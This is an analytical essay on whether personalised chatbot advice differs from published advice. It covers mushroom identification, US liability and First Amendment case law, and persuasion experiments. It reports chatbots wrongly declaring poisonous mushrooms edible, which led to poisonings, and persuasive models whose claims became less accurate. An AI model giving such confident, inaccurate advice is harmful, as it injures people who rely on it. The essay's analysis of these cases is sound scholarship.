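# Is Interactive, Personalised AI Advice Morally and Legally Different from Published Advice?

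## What separates a published page from a personal answer

People now ask AI chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini many questions they once took to a book, a website, a friend or a professional. Some of the answers are wrong, and some people have come to harm by acting on them. Lawyers, philosophers and researchers disagree about how to classify these answers. According to the parity argument, AI advice should carry no more moral or legal responsibility than the same words in a book, blog or podcast. Critics reply that a chatbot converses with one person about that person's own situation, and that this changes both how much harm bad advice can do and what its source owes the recipient.

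Many people ask chatbots for personal advice. Pew Research Center surveyed 3,488 US adults in June 2026 for *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* and found that 34% use chatbots for at least one health reason and 25% use them to work out what is causing symptoms. Another 2026 Pew survey, *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots*, found that 10% seek emotional support or advice from them. Kemp's Gallup study, *Where Americans and Canadians Turn for Financial Guidance*, found that 18% of Americans who had looked for financial guidance in the past year had used AI tools. In *What AI Chatbots Can Teach Us About Unmet Legal Needs*, the law reform charity JUSTICE reports that about one in six of 1,428 people in the UK with a recent legal dispute had consulted a chatbot about it, but only 6% of those users had no other source of help.

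Published advice is fixed in advance and offered in the same form to anyone who reads or hears it. Interactive advice is given in answer to a particular person, who can reply and get a further answer. The defining difference is the chance to reply, which lets either side supply a missing fact or clear up a misunderstanding, whereas a reader puzzled by a page can only reread it. Four other differences often, but not necessarily, accompany this one.

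A source that has information about the recipient can tailor its advice, changing the content or style to fit what it knows about that person. It might add a warning about the recipient's damaged liver, or it might change only the style by using an analogy from the recipient's job. A source may also keep a record from one exchange to the next. Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) point out in *Personalized to Persuade* that ChatGPT and Claude store information about a user's background and fit their responses to it.

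Another difference is who can see the advice. Reviewers and rival experts can find an error in a book, but only one person sees an error in a private chat, and that person asked because they didn't know the answer. The last difference is whether the recipient can blame, complain about or sue a person who made the judgement. The Legal Services Board's *AI tools show real promise to increase access to legal services* warns that people who use an AI legal tool directly may lack the professional oversight and complaints process that a regulated solicitor's clients have.

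### One question, seven sources

"Is this mushroom safe to eat?" is a good test question because it has a right answer and a wrong one can kill. Service Public's *Mushroom picking* (2026), a French government notice, says that French poison centres received reports of nearly 500 mushroom poisonings in September 2026, most of them from confusing an edible species with a toxic one. Guessing is also risky because only 17% of South Korea's native mushroom species are confirmed edible, according to the OECD's *South Korean Authorities Warn Against Using AI for Wild Mushroom Identification* (2026).

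A field guide describes mushrooms, and the reader has to match the description to the one they found. *极其不靠谱！用AI技术识别蘑菇是否有毒风险很高* (张 and 胡, 2026), a report for China's state broadcaster, quotes a mushroom specialist on how to distinguish two lookalikes. The deadly amanita has a ring on its stem and a cup at its base, while the pale termite mushroom has no ring and a very long root. A guide can print these differences, but it can't detect that a particular reader snapped the stem and left the base in the ground.

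A newspaper columnist who replies to a reader's letter is a mixed case. The reply addresses one person and takes up the details in the letter, but every subscriber reads it, and any mycologist among them can write in to object. The columnist knows only what the letter-writer thought to mention. (By the time the reply appears, the mushroom has rotted.)

A search engine returns a list of pages selected for the words typed in, perhaps adjusted for location or past searches. The pages are public, many have named authors, and the person searching decides which to trust. This description is becoming outdated because search results may now include AI-generated summaries. KFF's *Poll Finds One in Three Adults Have Used AI for Health Information* notes this when reporting that 68% of US adults had used search engines for health advice in the past year and 32% had used AI.

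Suppose a stranger on the forest path glances into the basket and says the mushrooms are fine. The stranger can turn one over and answer a question about it. But the stranger knows nothing about the person asking, will never see them again, and leaves no name, so most people discount such advice.

Unlike a published page, a friend who knows fungi can ask where the mushroom grew, ask to see its base, and remember that the asker mixed up two species last October. No licensing body oversees the friend, but the friend has a reputation and a friendship to lose, and so has reason to admit doubt.

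The doctor knows the patient's liver, medicines and history, keeps notes, and answers to a professional regulator, but may not know mushrooms. *A retrospective evaluation of mushroom ingestions in 421 dogs in Norway (2011–2022)* describes how the Norwegian poison centre fills that gap by retaining a professional mycologist, who identifies specimens from phone photographs sent with a description of the habitat and area. The mycologist's contract requires a reply within ten minutes. Working from a photograph can therefore be reasonable, but the mycologist also has the description, and is usually assessing a mushroom that someone may already have swallowed, where a false alarm does much less harm than a false all-clear.

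A chatbot asked to identify a mushroom has only the photograph and whatever the user types. In November 2025 a Japanese man in his seventies picked mushrooms he thought were shiitake or oyster mushrooms. The next day he took them to a botanical garden to have them checked, but the staff were unavailable, so he sent a photo to an AI instead. The answer matched his guess, according to SoraNews24's *Wakayama senior uses AI to identify wild mushrooms, gets poisoned shortly after* (2025). He grilled and ate them and ended up in an emergency room, Financial News' *What Is This Mushroom?* (2025) reports. In July 2026 a family of three in the Chinese province of Guizhou fell ill after an AI identified their mushrooms as non-toxic, 张 and 胡 report. The experts they interviewed explain that photo recognition measures how closely a picture resembles labelled pictures of a species, and only then looks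 up whether that species is poisonous. The base of the mushroom is the most important detail, and a photo may not show it.

A chatbot also has no single answer to inspect, whereas a guide has one page. *Can Vision-Language Models Stay Helpful When Facing Implicit Risks?* (2026), a study of models that take images as well as text, reproduces several model versions' responses to one request for help cooking the mushrooms in a photo. The base version identified them as apparent death caps, described them as unsafe, and then gave cooking methods for edible kinds. Another version declined to identify the species and offered cooking methods on the condition that the user was sure the mushrooms were edible. The photo established neither species nor edibility, so the second response was better supported, even though the first was more alarming.

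Alarming people also does harm. Boursorama's *Manger du moisi, c'est grave ?* (2026) reports that thousands of people made anxious by a quick AI search have been tying up the phone lines of French poison centres since the summer of 2026.

| Source | Can the asker follow up? | Information about the asker | Record of earlier exchanges | Can others see and criticise it? | Does a person stand behind it? |
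|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Field guide | No | None | None | Yes | Author and publisher |
| Columnist answering a letter | Slowly, by another letter | What the letter contains | Back issues | Yes | Columnist and newspaper |
| Search engine | By a new search | Search terms, perhaps location and history | Sometimes | The pages, yes; the list of results, hardly | Authors of the pages, where named |
| Stranger | Yes, briefly | What is visible or mentioned | None | Only bystanders | Barely |
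| Friend who knows fungi | Yes | A great deal | Yes | Rarely | Yes, personally |
| Doctor | Yes | Medical history and examination | Yes, in notes | Regulators and colleagues, if needed | Yes, professionally |
| Chatbot shown a photo | Yes, at any hour | What the user types, shows or has stored | Often | Not unless the user shares it | A company, but no one who judged this mushroom |

The chatbot's row matches no other. It is closest to the friend's in the first three columns and to the stranger's in the last two. This is an odd combination, since people usually trust a friend because of what the last column describes.

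These features depend more on how the advice is arranged than on the technology, so they can change. A user can turn stored memory off. In 2024 an administrator or the platform could put a chatbot into a public space, as happened with "FungiFriend" in a Facebook group for identifying mushrooms. 404 Media's *AI Chatbot Added to Mushroom Foraging Facebook Group Immediately Gives Tips* reported that it gave instructions for sautéing a mushroom that accumulates arsenic, though other members could see the mistake. A printed page can also lack an accountable author. *Mycologists warn of ‘life or death’ consequences* (Mollman, 2023) described foraging guides written with chatbots and sold on Amazon. Such guides are published advice, yet perhaps nobody with foraging experience was behind them.

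### Four legal notions

Most of the prominent litigation over chatbot advice is American. *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?* (Tone, 2026) is a useful plain-language account of the law, written for FIRE, a free-speech organisation that wants courts to treat most chatbot information as they treat books.

Negligence is carelessness that injures someone. The injured person must prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care (a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions against harming them), that the defendant breached it, and that the breach caused the injury. If there was no duty, the claim fails, however foolish the defendant's advice was. A doctor who tells a patient to eat a death cap probably owes that patient a duty of care, but the stranger on the path probably doesn't.

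Under strict product liability, the maker of a defective product that injures someone must pay even if it took every reasonable precaution. Tone gives the example of an accelerator pedal that sticks. A buyer can't inspect every part of a car, and the manufacturer is better placed to find the fault and insure against it. With chatbots, the dispute is over whether words on a screen count as a product at all.

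The First Amendment to the US Constitution restrains the government from restricting speech, and it also applies to lawsuits between private parties. The Supreme Court established this in *New York Times Co. v. Sullivan* in 1964, after an Alabama jury had awarded a public official $500,000 over an advertisement containing factual errors. The Court held that a court exercises state power when it applies state law to make someone pay for speech. This is why free speech was a consideration in *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons*, a case about a mushroom encyclopedia that contained errors. The First Amendment doesn't make speakers immune from liability, and doctors still pay damages for negligent advice.

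Strict scrutiny is the hardest test a US court applies to a law that restricts speech. The government must show that the law serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored to it, meaning that it restricts no more speech than necessary. A statute that forbade chatbots to discuss wild mushrooms, for example, would surely serve a compelling interest in preventing deaths, but it would also block accurate warnings, and a court would ask why a narrower rule wouldn't work. Strict scrutiny doesn't automatically govern every injury lawsuit, so a defendant who shows that the First Amendment applies has not yet won.

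Early rulings should be read with some caution. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss product liability and negligence claims over a teenager's suicide in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, as Rinkerman (2026) explains in *Allegedly Injurious Chatbot Output In Civil And Criminal Contexts*. At that stage, a judge assumes the claimant's factual allegations are true and asks only whether the law would then allow a claim, so the ruling left open whether the chatbot was defective and whether it caused the death.

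### What an experiment can settle

*Why AI might be behind a surge in cases of mushroom poisoning* (Yang, 2026) reports that French specialists suspect AI identification is behind a jump in poisonings. Service Public says poison centres found that recognition apps had contributed to some of the mix-ups. This is good evidence that apps mislead some people, but it doesn't show whether foragers who use apps are harmed more often than those who don't, because people whose app correctly warned them off never call a poison centre, and those who rely on an app may be less experienced to begin with.

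Random assignment deals with the second problem. Researchers let chance decide who gets the chatbot and who gets, say, a field guide, so that the groups differ on average only in that respect. The group that goes without the thing under study is the control group, and what it receives instead affects what the study can show. Yazan and colleagues had 407 people read an expert recommendation about a fictional flood-defence budget and then chat with an assistant that argued against the experts. Chance decided whether the assistant was warm or neutral, and whether it drew its explanations from the participant's work and hobbies. The comparison isolates the effect of warmth and of that kind of tailoring, but it can't show what conversation adds to reading, because every participant had a conversation.

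Without the right control group, an experiment can appear to show an effect that doesn't exist. Yazan and colleagues describe three earlier experiments on political persuasion in which personalisation appeared to be the most effective strategy. A fourth experiment added a group that received unpersonalised answers, and there was no significant difference between personalised and unpersonalised answers.

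Results also look larger or smaller depending on whether they are given as absolute or relative changes. The share of US adults who use AI for health information at least monthly rose from 17% to 29% in two years, according to KFF (2026). This can correctly be described as a rise of 12 percentage points or a relative increase of about 71%. The gap between the two figures is much wider for rare harms. A risk that rises from one in a thousand to two in a thousand has doubled, but the absolute increase is a tenth of a percentage point.

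Changing someone's opinion does not by itself harm them. Yazan and colleagues distinguish persuasion, a change in attitude, from reliance, which is following the advice in a decision. They measured persuasion by shifts in participants' confidence, and reliance by whether participants changed their decision on the budget. Even reliance does no damage when the advice is good, and in their fictional scenario neither the experts nor the assistant had the correct answer. A wrong answer about a mushroom causes a poisoning only if the person believes it, acts on it, and would not have eaten the mushroom otherwise. That last condition calls for a counterfactual comparison between what the person did with the AI's advice and what they could have found and done without it. The Japanese forager already thought he had shiitake or oyster mushrooms. Without the chatbot, he might have waited for the garden's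 staff to come back, or he might have eaten them that evening anyway.

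## The argument that AI advice should be treated like a book

American courts have repeatedly refused to make publishers pay when readers followed printed instructions and got hurt. The parity argument extends that refusal to the companies that develop chatbots. Spelled out, it has five premises:

1. A chatbot's output consists of information and ideas.
2. Publishers owe readers no duty to guarantee that information and ideas are accurate.
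3. Adults can weigh what they read and reject it.
4. Making developers pay for bad advice would suppress useful information as well.
5. Nothing that distinguishes a chatbot from a book undermines premises 1 to 4.

If all five premises are true, a developer should be no more responsible for a chatbot's advice than a publisher is for the same words in print. Premises 2 to 4 come from older disputes over books, songs and games. Under premise 1, the rules that came out of those disputes also cover chatbots, and under premise 5, there is no good reason to make an exception for them.

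### The mushroom encyclopedia

The leading precedent is *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), decided by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Two mushroom enthusiasts had bought *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* and in 1988 used its descriptions to decide which wild mushrooms were safe to eat. They became critically ill after eating the ones they picked, and both needed liver transplants. They sued the book's American publisher, Putnam, alleging that the book was wrong about how to identify the deadliest species.

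Two British authors wrote the book and a British company published it. Putnam bought finished copies to sell in the United States and did not edit the book. The judge ruled for Putnam without a trial, and the appeals court agreed.

The enthusiasts argued that the book was a defective product, which would have made Putnam strictly liable. Judge Joseph Sneed disagreed, writing that the paper and print in a volume of Shakespeare's sonnets may be a product, but the ideas and expression are not. Strict liability developed for physical things such as tyres and insecticides, and Sneed feared that applying it to words would stop people from writing about anything that might lead to an injury. The enthusiasts then proposed limiting the rule to books that teach a dangerous physical activity, but Sneed saw no clear line between a book on how to exercise properly and one on how to live a good life.

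The plaintiffs had a stronger argument from aeronautical charts, which several courts had already held to be products, although a chart is only information printed on paper. Sneed answered that a chart is a technical tool, like a compass, whereas the encyclopedia was like a book on how to use a compass. He added that software that fails to produce the result it was designed for might be a tool of the same kind.

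The negligence claim failed because Putnam had no duty to investigate whether the book was accurate. Nor did it have to print a warning that the information was incomplete, since it would have had to investigate the book to know what to warn about. Sneed allowed that a publisher can take on a duty voluntarily, as the magazine *Good Housekeeping* did when it examined a product and gave it a seal of guarantee. He also thought that a claim of deliberate misrepresentation might be stronger.

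The court applied California negligence law and treated the First Amendment as one more reason not to create a duty to check facts. It did not hold that the Constitution forbids such a duty, so another state's courts or legislature could create one, although they would then have to address whether the Constitution permits it.

### Textbooks, games, songs and television

Several other courts reached the same conclusion as Sneed. In *Lewin v. McCreight* (1987), readers were following instructions in a metalsmithing book to mix a mordant, a chemical for treating metal, when it exploded. The federal court in Michigan refused to hold the publisher liable, and Tone quotes its concern about "potentially unlimited liability". Another court ruled against a nursing student who was injured by a constipation remedy from a nursing textbook. The Pennsylvania Superior Court ruled for the publisher of *The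 Last Chance Diet* in a case about Patricia Smith, who died after following the book's liquid protein diet. The rule is still in use. The Daily Journal's *Judge: publishers have no duty to investigate accuracy of books* (2024) reports that a Los Angeles judge rejected what he called an "unprecedented duty to verify the factual accuracy of every book".

Defenders of parity also rely on cases about entertainment, which help them less. In the Sixth Circuit's *Watters v. TSR, Inc* (1990), a mother sued the maker of the game Dungeons & Dragons after her son's suicide. She said that the game had come to dominate his mind and that the company should have warned of the danger. The appeals court held that the company could not have foreseen the death, and it expressly declined to decide the free-speech question, though Tone presents the case as a free-speech precedent. The boy's mother had seen no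 sign of danger, and nothing in the game encouraged or mentioned suicide. The court also treated suicide as an event that normally breaks the chain of causation, with exceptions such as a jailer who knows that a prisoner is suicidal and fails to take precautions. The company knew nothing about this boy, whereas a chatbot's user may have typed in the fact that makes an injury foreseeable.

*McCollum v. CBS* concerned a suicide that Ozzy Osbourne's song "Suicide Solution" had allegedly inspired. According to Tone, the California court considered how a duty of care would affect the wider community, and concluded that it would limit what artists felt able to write. That is a good reason to protect songs, but hardly anyone turns to a song for advice, so *Winter* and the textbook cases are much more relevant here.

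The suit against Netflix seems closer still, because it involved personalisation. Isabella Herndon, who was 15, died by suicide in April 2017 after watching *13 Reasons Why*, a drama about a teenager's suicide. Her family sued for negligence and failure to warn (Ninth Circuit, 2024). To get around *Winter*, their lawyers attacked the recommendation system instead of the show, alleging that Netflix had used data about individual viewers to steer vulnerable children towards it. A federal trial judge dismissed the case in January 2022. Tone quotes the judge's response to the argument about recommendations: "Without the content, there would be no claim." The judge also held that the family had sued too late and that the girl's siblings had no right to sue, according to a law firm's summary, Loeb & Loeb's *Estate of B.H. v. Netflix* (2022).

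Tone cites the Netflix case as the most recent in the line, but it has since lost much of its value as a precedent. The appeals court upheld the dismissal in February 2024 on procedural grounds and did not reach the First Amendment, as FIRE's *Herndon v. Netflix, Inc* acknowledges. On 24 February 2025, the Supreme Court vacated that judgment and sent the case back, as the docket for the U.S. Supreme Court's *The Estate of Isabella "Bella" Herndon, et al. v. Netflix, Inc* (2024) shows. It told the appeals court to reconsider in light of a new ruling on when federal courts lose jurisdiction. In the Ninth Circuit's *Faulk v. Jeld-Wen, Inc* (2025), a dispute about windows, that ruling led the judges to throw out a trial court's dismissal and direct that the case return to state court unless the defendants could find another basis for federal jurisdiction. If the Netflix case goes the same way,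 the trial judge's remark about content will show only how one judge reasoned.

### The argument as its defenders now make it

Tone compares a chatbot to published content and to a stranger. Under the first comparison, a chatbot that explains a scientific concept or how to fix a leaky roof does what an encyclopedia does, and its developer should have the same protection as an encyclopedia's publisher. Tone admits that a chatbot also converses at length and gives guidance well beyond static information about a mushroom. For that guidance, he uses the comparison to a stranger and cites *Yania v. Bigan* (1959), in which a Pennsylvania coal operator taunted a business visitor into jumping into a trench full of water, where the visitor drowned. The state's Supreme Court held that the operator was not liable for the taunting, because an adult "in full possession of all his mental faculties" can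 decide for himself whether to listen.

This is a weak precedent for bad information. The visitor could see the trench and the water, and the taunt contained nothing false about either. A forager who is told that a death cap is edible cannot see the danger. The court's wording also excludes children and people whose judgement is impaired, who appear in many of the saddest chatbot cases.

To show that the principle still applies online, Tone quotes law professor Jane Bambauer, who says courts are likely to treat "generally available speech" as buyer beware unless the speaker gives some kind of warranty. Tone thinks chatbots' well-known tendency to make things up should put their users on the same notice. But a private reply to one person's question is not generally available, so applying Bambauer's remark to it requires a further argument.

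In *AI + 1A*, a paper for the think tank TechFreedom, Barthold (2026) bases the case directly on the First Amendment. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made people return a postcard before the post office would deliver communist propaganda from abroad, because the law violated the addressee's own right to receive it. Barthold infers that people have a right to receive a chatbot's output whether or not any human wrote it. He adds that the government can't get around that right by targeting the supplier. When Los Angeles convicted a bookseller for stocking an obscene book, the Supreme Court objected that the law behind the conviction would make shops carry fewer books, and so restrict what the public could read.

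Barthold's other argument is that developers exercise editorial control when they choose the training data, decide what the model should aim for and limit what it will produce. He compares these decisions to a newspaper editor's or a parade organiser's, and cites *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the Supreme Court described the curation of social media feeds as protected editorial activity. This argument has weaker support, because Barthold concedes that this part of *Moody* was not strictly necessary to the result, and EPIC's *Ninth Circuit Rejects NetChoice's Attack on California's Addictive Feed Regulation* reports that the appeals court has since read *Moody* as leaving open which algorithmic feeds count as expression.

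The listener's right is the better foundation, and Barthold calls it the stronger of the two. Dobson Santiago also starts from it in *The Listener's First Amendment*, and notes that Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson argued on much the same grounds in "Freedom of Speech and AI Output" (2023).

The comparison also extends to podcasters and influencers, who recommend diets and remedies to huge audiences, often with little evidence. On the parity argument, there is no reason to hold a chatbot to a stricter standard. A New York case about the television doctor Mehmet Oz lends this some support. According to the law firm Duane Morris, a viewer whose neuropathy had dulled the feeling in his feet tried a hot-rice remedy from the show and suffered third-degree burns. He said that he trusted Oz as he would his own physician. The judge ruled that Oz owed no physician's duty of care to a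 television audience, because he had no doctor-patient relationship with the viewer.

If a doctor owes his viewers no such duty, an influencer without a medical degree presumably doesn't either. But Oz had no way of knowing that this viewer couldn't feel heat. If the same man had told a chatbot about his neuropathy, asked how to warm his feet, and received the same hot rice advice, ignorance of his condition would be no excuse.

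### What defenders of parity concede

None of these writers wants complete immunity. Lyons (2026), in *AI Speech is Protected, But Not Immune From Liability*, accepts that people can sue over defamation and that the First Amendment does not protect incitement or true threats. Barthold would let a state prohibit chatbots from falsely claiming to hold a professional licence. He would also allow a ban on deception that induces reliance, such as telling a user to skip the doctor and take a particular drug. He might also accept a required notice about what users give up by not hiring a professional. In a footnote, he grants that some families might overcome a First Amendment defence by showing that a chatbot actively facilitated a suicide, though he thinks the bar should be high.

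Tone's main concession is that a stranger who explains in general terms how robberies happen is in a different position from one who hears about a plan to rob a particular bank and coaches the robber through it. The First Amendment doesn't protect speech that is integral to a crime.

Tone also mentions *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), in which a federal appeals court allowed a claim that the publisher of a manual for contract killers had aided and abetted a murderer who used it. Many free-speech advocates dislike the ruling, and it may not apply widely. For the purposes of that appeal, the publisher had conceded that it intended criminals to use the manual, which no AI developer is likely to concede about a chatbot. Tone adds that the Supreme Court later rejected a suit against Twitter by the families of terrorism victims, because they mostly complained of what the company had failed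 to do. A developer whose only fault was doing too little to prevent harm would have the same defence to a claim of aiding and abetting, though not necessarily to a claim of negligence.

These concessions weaken premise 5 more than they first appear to. Coaching differs from explaining because the coach knows what this person is about to do. Deception that induces reliance is worse than an ordinary mistake because of how the source presents itself to someone who is deciding whether to trust it. So defenders of parity already accept that what a source knows about the recipient, and how it presents itself to them, can change what it is responsible for. They deny that ordinary chatbot advice involves enough of either to do so. Tone's reason is that no developer can keep track of what hundreds of millions of users intend. That is true of the developer's staff, but it leaves open what the developer's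 software could detect.

### Testing the first four premises

Premise 1, that a chatbot's output consists of information and ideas, holds for most of what people ask for. Lyons (2026), in *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?*, points out that courts already protect recipes, instruction manuals and drug prices. The premise is weaker when a user wants a result. Someone who uploads a photo of a mushroom and asks what it is wants a reading, as a pilot does from a chart, and Sneed's remark about software fits that case better than his remarks about books. Barthold objects that a book is a product too and that a chatbot's whole purpose is to talk, but courts held the makers of aeronautical charts strictly liable even though a chart's whole purpose is to convey information.

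Even where premise 1 is true, it doesn't by itself protect developers from liability. A doctor's advice is also information and ideas, yet patients can sue for malpractice over it. As Dobson Santiago says, speech can be covered by the First Amendment and still lead to liability. (In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the judge was not yet prepared even to call the output speech.) Lyons thinks developers would nearly always win, because a claim that words caused an injury targets their content and so faces strict scrutiny, even if the lawyers call it a claim about faulty design. That view is hard to reconcile with ordinary malpractice suits. Dobson Santiago agrees with Lyons that the label shouldn't be decisive, since a chatbot's design and its output are often the same thing, but would have courts ask in each case whether a rule targets ideas or the way a company built the system.

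Premise 2, that publishers owe no duty to guarantee accuracy, is well established, but a developer doesn't much resemble Putnam. Putnam sold finished copies of a book that other people had written, and the forager could in principle have sued its authors instead of Putnam. A chatbot's answer has no separate author to sue. Barthold's two aims conflict here, because the more editorial control a developer has over the output, the less it resembles an importer of finished books.

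However, authorship can't be the whole explanation. The cases Sneed listed include one over a misstatement in a Planned Parenthood pamphlet on contraception and one over an inaccurate description of bonds in the *Wall Street Journal*. Those organisations were responsible for the content themselves, and they won too. Like Putnam, each had published one text for the general public. If that is why they had no duty, the precedents don't easily apply to a source that writes a new text for each person.

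A publisher can also be morally at fault without being legally liable. A court may refuse to impose a duty because of how lawsuits would affect every other publisher, which doesn't show that the publisher being sued behaved well. For example, a company does something wrong if it sells a mushroom guide without having anyone check the pages on deadly species.

Premise 3, that adults can weigh what they read and reject it, might be a principle about how the law should treat adults or a claim about how well they judge. There is a good case for it as a principle. FIRE's *The case for treating adults as adults* argues that liability for the psychological effects of a chatbot's words would make developers treat every adult as if they were on suicide watch, and that freedom includes the freedom to be mistaken. FIRE accepts that AI can influence adults, but says they are not helpless against it.

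If the premise is that readers are able to judge the advice they get, whether it holds depends on the subject. Most people can evaluate an argument about taxes, but a forager who needs help identifying a mushroom can't tell whether the identification is correct. Tone contrasts readers with car buyers, who can't inspect every component, but a beginner with a mushroom guide is in much the same position. Knowing that chatbots sometimes make things up doesn't help much, because it doesn't tell the user which answer is wrong.

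Still, this objection applies as much to books as to chatbots. The readers in *Winter* couldn't detect the error either, and they lost their case. Premise 3 is a reason to treat the two differently only if conversation makes people better or worse at judging advice.

Premise 4, that liability would suppress useful information, is a prediction about how companies would behave. Tone gives a plausible mechanism. A newspaper can read every sentence before printing it, but a developer can't review answers that don't exist until someone asks, so it might protect itself by making the chatbot refuse whole subjects. Barthold expects the poorest people to suffer most from this, because a chatbot may be the only legal or medical advice they can get. Nearly all the chatbot users in the JUSTICE survey of people with legal disputes had another source of help, which gives some reason to doubt this, although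 an average for all users is weak evidence about the poorest.

How much useful information would disappear depends on the kind of liability. Companies would have more reason to withhold answers under strict liability, where care is no defence, than under negligence. Unlike a printer, a chatbot can also ask for a photo of the stem's base before it answers, or say that no photo is good enough and suggest a local expert. Researchers could test whether liability suppresses useful information by comparing what chatbots refuse to discuss before and after a change in the law, and checking how many of the lost answers had been correct. If most had been, the loss would be serious, and people wouldn't know what they had missed.

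### How far premise 5 is a question of fact

According to premise 5, nothing that distinguishes a chatbot from a book undermines the rest of the argument. Lyons offers as precedent *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), in which the Supreme Court held that violent video games are protected speech even though the player takes part in the action and decides how it ends. So interaction doesn't remove First Amendment protection. It could still affect the duty of care, as it does for doctors, whose consultations are also conversations. Also, people playing a violent game aren't normally seeking advice about what to do in real life.

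Tone's two comparisons don't fill the gap, because a chatbot can have a book's apparent expertise, reply as a stranger can, and remember what the user has disclosed. Neither *Winter* nor *Yania* contains any evidence on the factual question of whether this combination makes bad advice more dangerous.

Experiments could provide some evidence about premise 5. Researchers could give one group a wrong answer on a fixed page and another group the same wrong answer in conversation, then count how many people in each group act on it. Similar numbers would support the premise. If more people followed the bad advice after a conversation, that would count against it, and if asking questions helped people catch the mistake, there would be a case for treating chatbots more leniently than books. A second experiment could keep the conversation the same and vary what the system knows about the user. Researchers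 could also measure whether people discount a chatbot's advice as they would a stranger's, and how often chatbots endorse a mistaken belief that the user already held, which a printed page cannot do on request.

Even if chatbot advice differs greatly from published advice, chatbots might not do more harm overall. Settling that would require a counterfactual comparison that counts both the injuries good advice prevented and those bad advice caused.

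In the Dungeons & Dragons case, the company won largely because it had no way of foreseeing what would happen to one player. Researchers could use conversation records to test whether chatbot developers are in the same position. They could measure how often users mention the damaged liver, the numb feet or the planned crime before the harmful answer arrives, and how reliably the software can recognise such facts without raising constant false alarms. Developers can fairly make the same defence if the software rarely receives these facts or can't recognise them, but that defence will be much harder to use if it often receives them and can recognise them.

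## What answering back adds to persuasion

If the parity argument's fifth premise is true, bad advice should be about as easy to resist in conversation as in print. Testing this requires separating the effect of conversation from the effect of tailoring, since either can occur without the other. The stranger on the path can explain away a mushroom's odd smell without knowing anything about the forager. A printed letter can be tailored to the reader's age and medical history, but the reader can't question it and get an answer.

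Replying could make a source more persuasive in several ways. The source can rebut the objection that is holding this person back, whereas an author has to guess what readers will object to. A conversation can also supply more facts, and it may hold attention for longer. It can draw out commitments too. Someone who has just agreed that child poverty is a scandal, and that petitions sometimes work, may find it awkward to refuse to sign one. A longer or livelier page could also provide more facts and hold attention, so the parity argument is stronger if conversation persuades mainly through facts than if it persuades mainly through rebuttals and commitments.

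### Conversation against a 200-word message

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) compared the two formats directly. Its three experiments involved 76,977 UK adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked to a model instructed to argue for one side, and then rated the statement again. They could leave after two exchanges and still be paid, but the average conversation lasted seven exchanges and nine minutes. The researchers measured persuasion as the difference between these participants' final ratings and those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

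Other participants read a 200-word persuasive message from GPT-4o or GPT-4.5, two of OpenAI's models. Conversation shifted opinion more than the message did, by 2.94 points (41%) for GPT-4o and 3.60 points (52%) for GPT-4.5. GPT-4.5's conversations shifted opinion by 10.51 points in total, so its message must have shifted opinion by about 6.9 points. For GPT-4o, the reported differences imply about 7.2 points for the message and 10.1 for the conversation. A message that takes a minute to read therefore had 66% to 71% of the effect of a conversation.

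A month later, between 36% and 42% of the persuasive effect of conversations with GPT-4o remained. That figure covers only the conversations, so it doesn't show whether they were still more persuasive than the message.

This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of replying, because nine minutes of conversation contains far more than 200 words. The people who talked to a model also got more facts and spent longer on the subject. The rest of the experiment suggests that the facts mattered a great deal. Telling a model to use facts and evidence, rather than just to be as persuasive as possible, raised its effect from 8.34 to 10.60 points, or 27%. Post-training, in which developers adjust a model after it has learned from a huge body of text, could raise persuasiveness by as much as 51%. Scale mattered less, with ten times as much computing power adding about 1.6 points. Personalisation had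 the smallest effect, averaging 0.43 points.

The changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. Fact-checking rated 81% of all claims as accurate. But when the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the most persuasive combinations of model and method, about 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with an average of 16%. The false claims seem more like a by-product of making so many claims than the source of the persuasion, because a model told to make things up was no more convincing. This is a serious problem for people seeking advice, who may act on a single false claim.

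### Removing the facts or the replies

Experiments on conspiracy theories go further in separating the effect of facts from the effect of conversation. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against the theory over three rounds. Belief fell by about 20% and had not recovered two months later. Corrected data posted in September 2026 reduce the number of believers in the main analyses from 2,190 to 2,044 and leave the 20% unchanged. The control group chatted about something unrelated, so the experiment showed that the dialogues worked but didn't test whether a good article would have worked as well.

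Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, found that the dialogues also work on people who take the AI for a human, so deference to a machine they think is neutral does not fully explain the effect. Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, even concluded that chatbots succeed despite people's awareness that they are AI.

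Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, then removed possible causes one at a time in two experiments with 2,193 people. They warned some participants that the AI would try to change their minds, and presented the exchange to others as a debate. They told the model to inform people instead of persuading them, or roughly halved the length of its replies. None of these changes detectably weakened the effect. But when they told the model to persuade without evidence or reasoning, belief fell by 3.8 points instead of 10.9. The experiment could reliably detect only differences of at least six or seven points, more than half of the full effect, so warmth or length could still contribute modestly.

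Their second experiment replaced the dialogue with a single message. Belief fell by 14.6 points after a dialogue, 11.8 after the message, and 1.4 in a control group that discussed something else. Costello and colleagues estimate that the message had 79% of the dialogue's effect, with a plausible range from 58% to 101%. This is close to the 66% and 71% from the British political experiments, even though the subject, country and models were different. One message produces most of the effect, though further conversation probably adds something.

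However, the model wrote that message in response to reasons the participant had just typed, so it was closer to a columnist's answer to a reader's letter than to a page in a book. The researchers had removed the second and third replies but kept the first. No group read a general article about their conspiracy theories, so the experiment doesn't show how much even one reply to a person's own reasons adds to persuasion.

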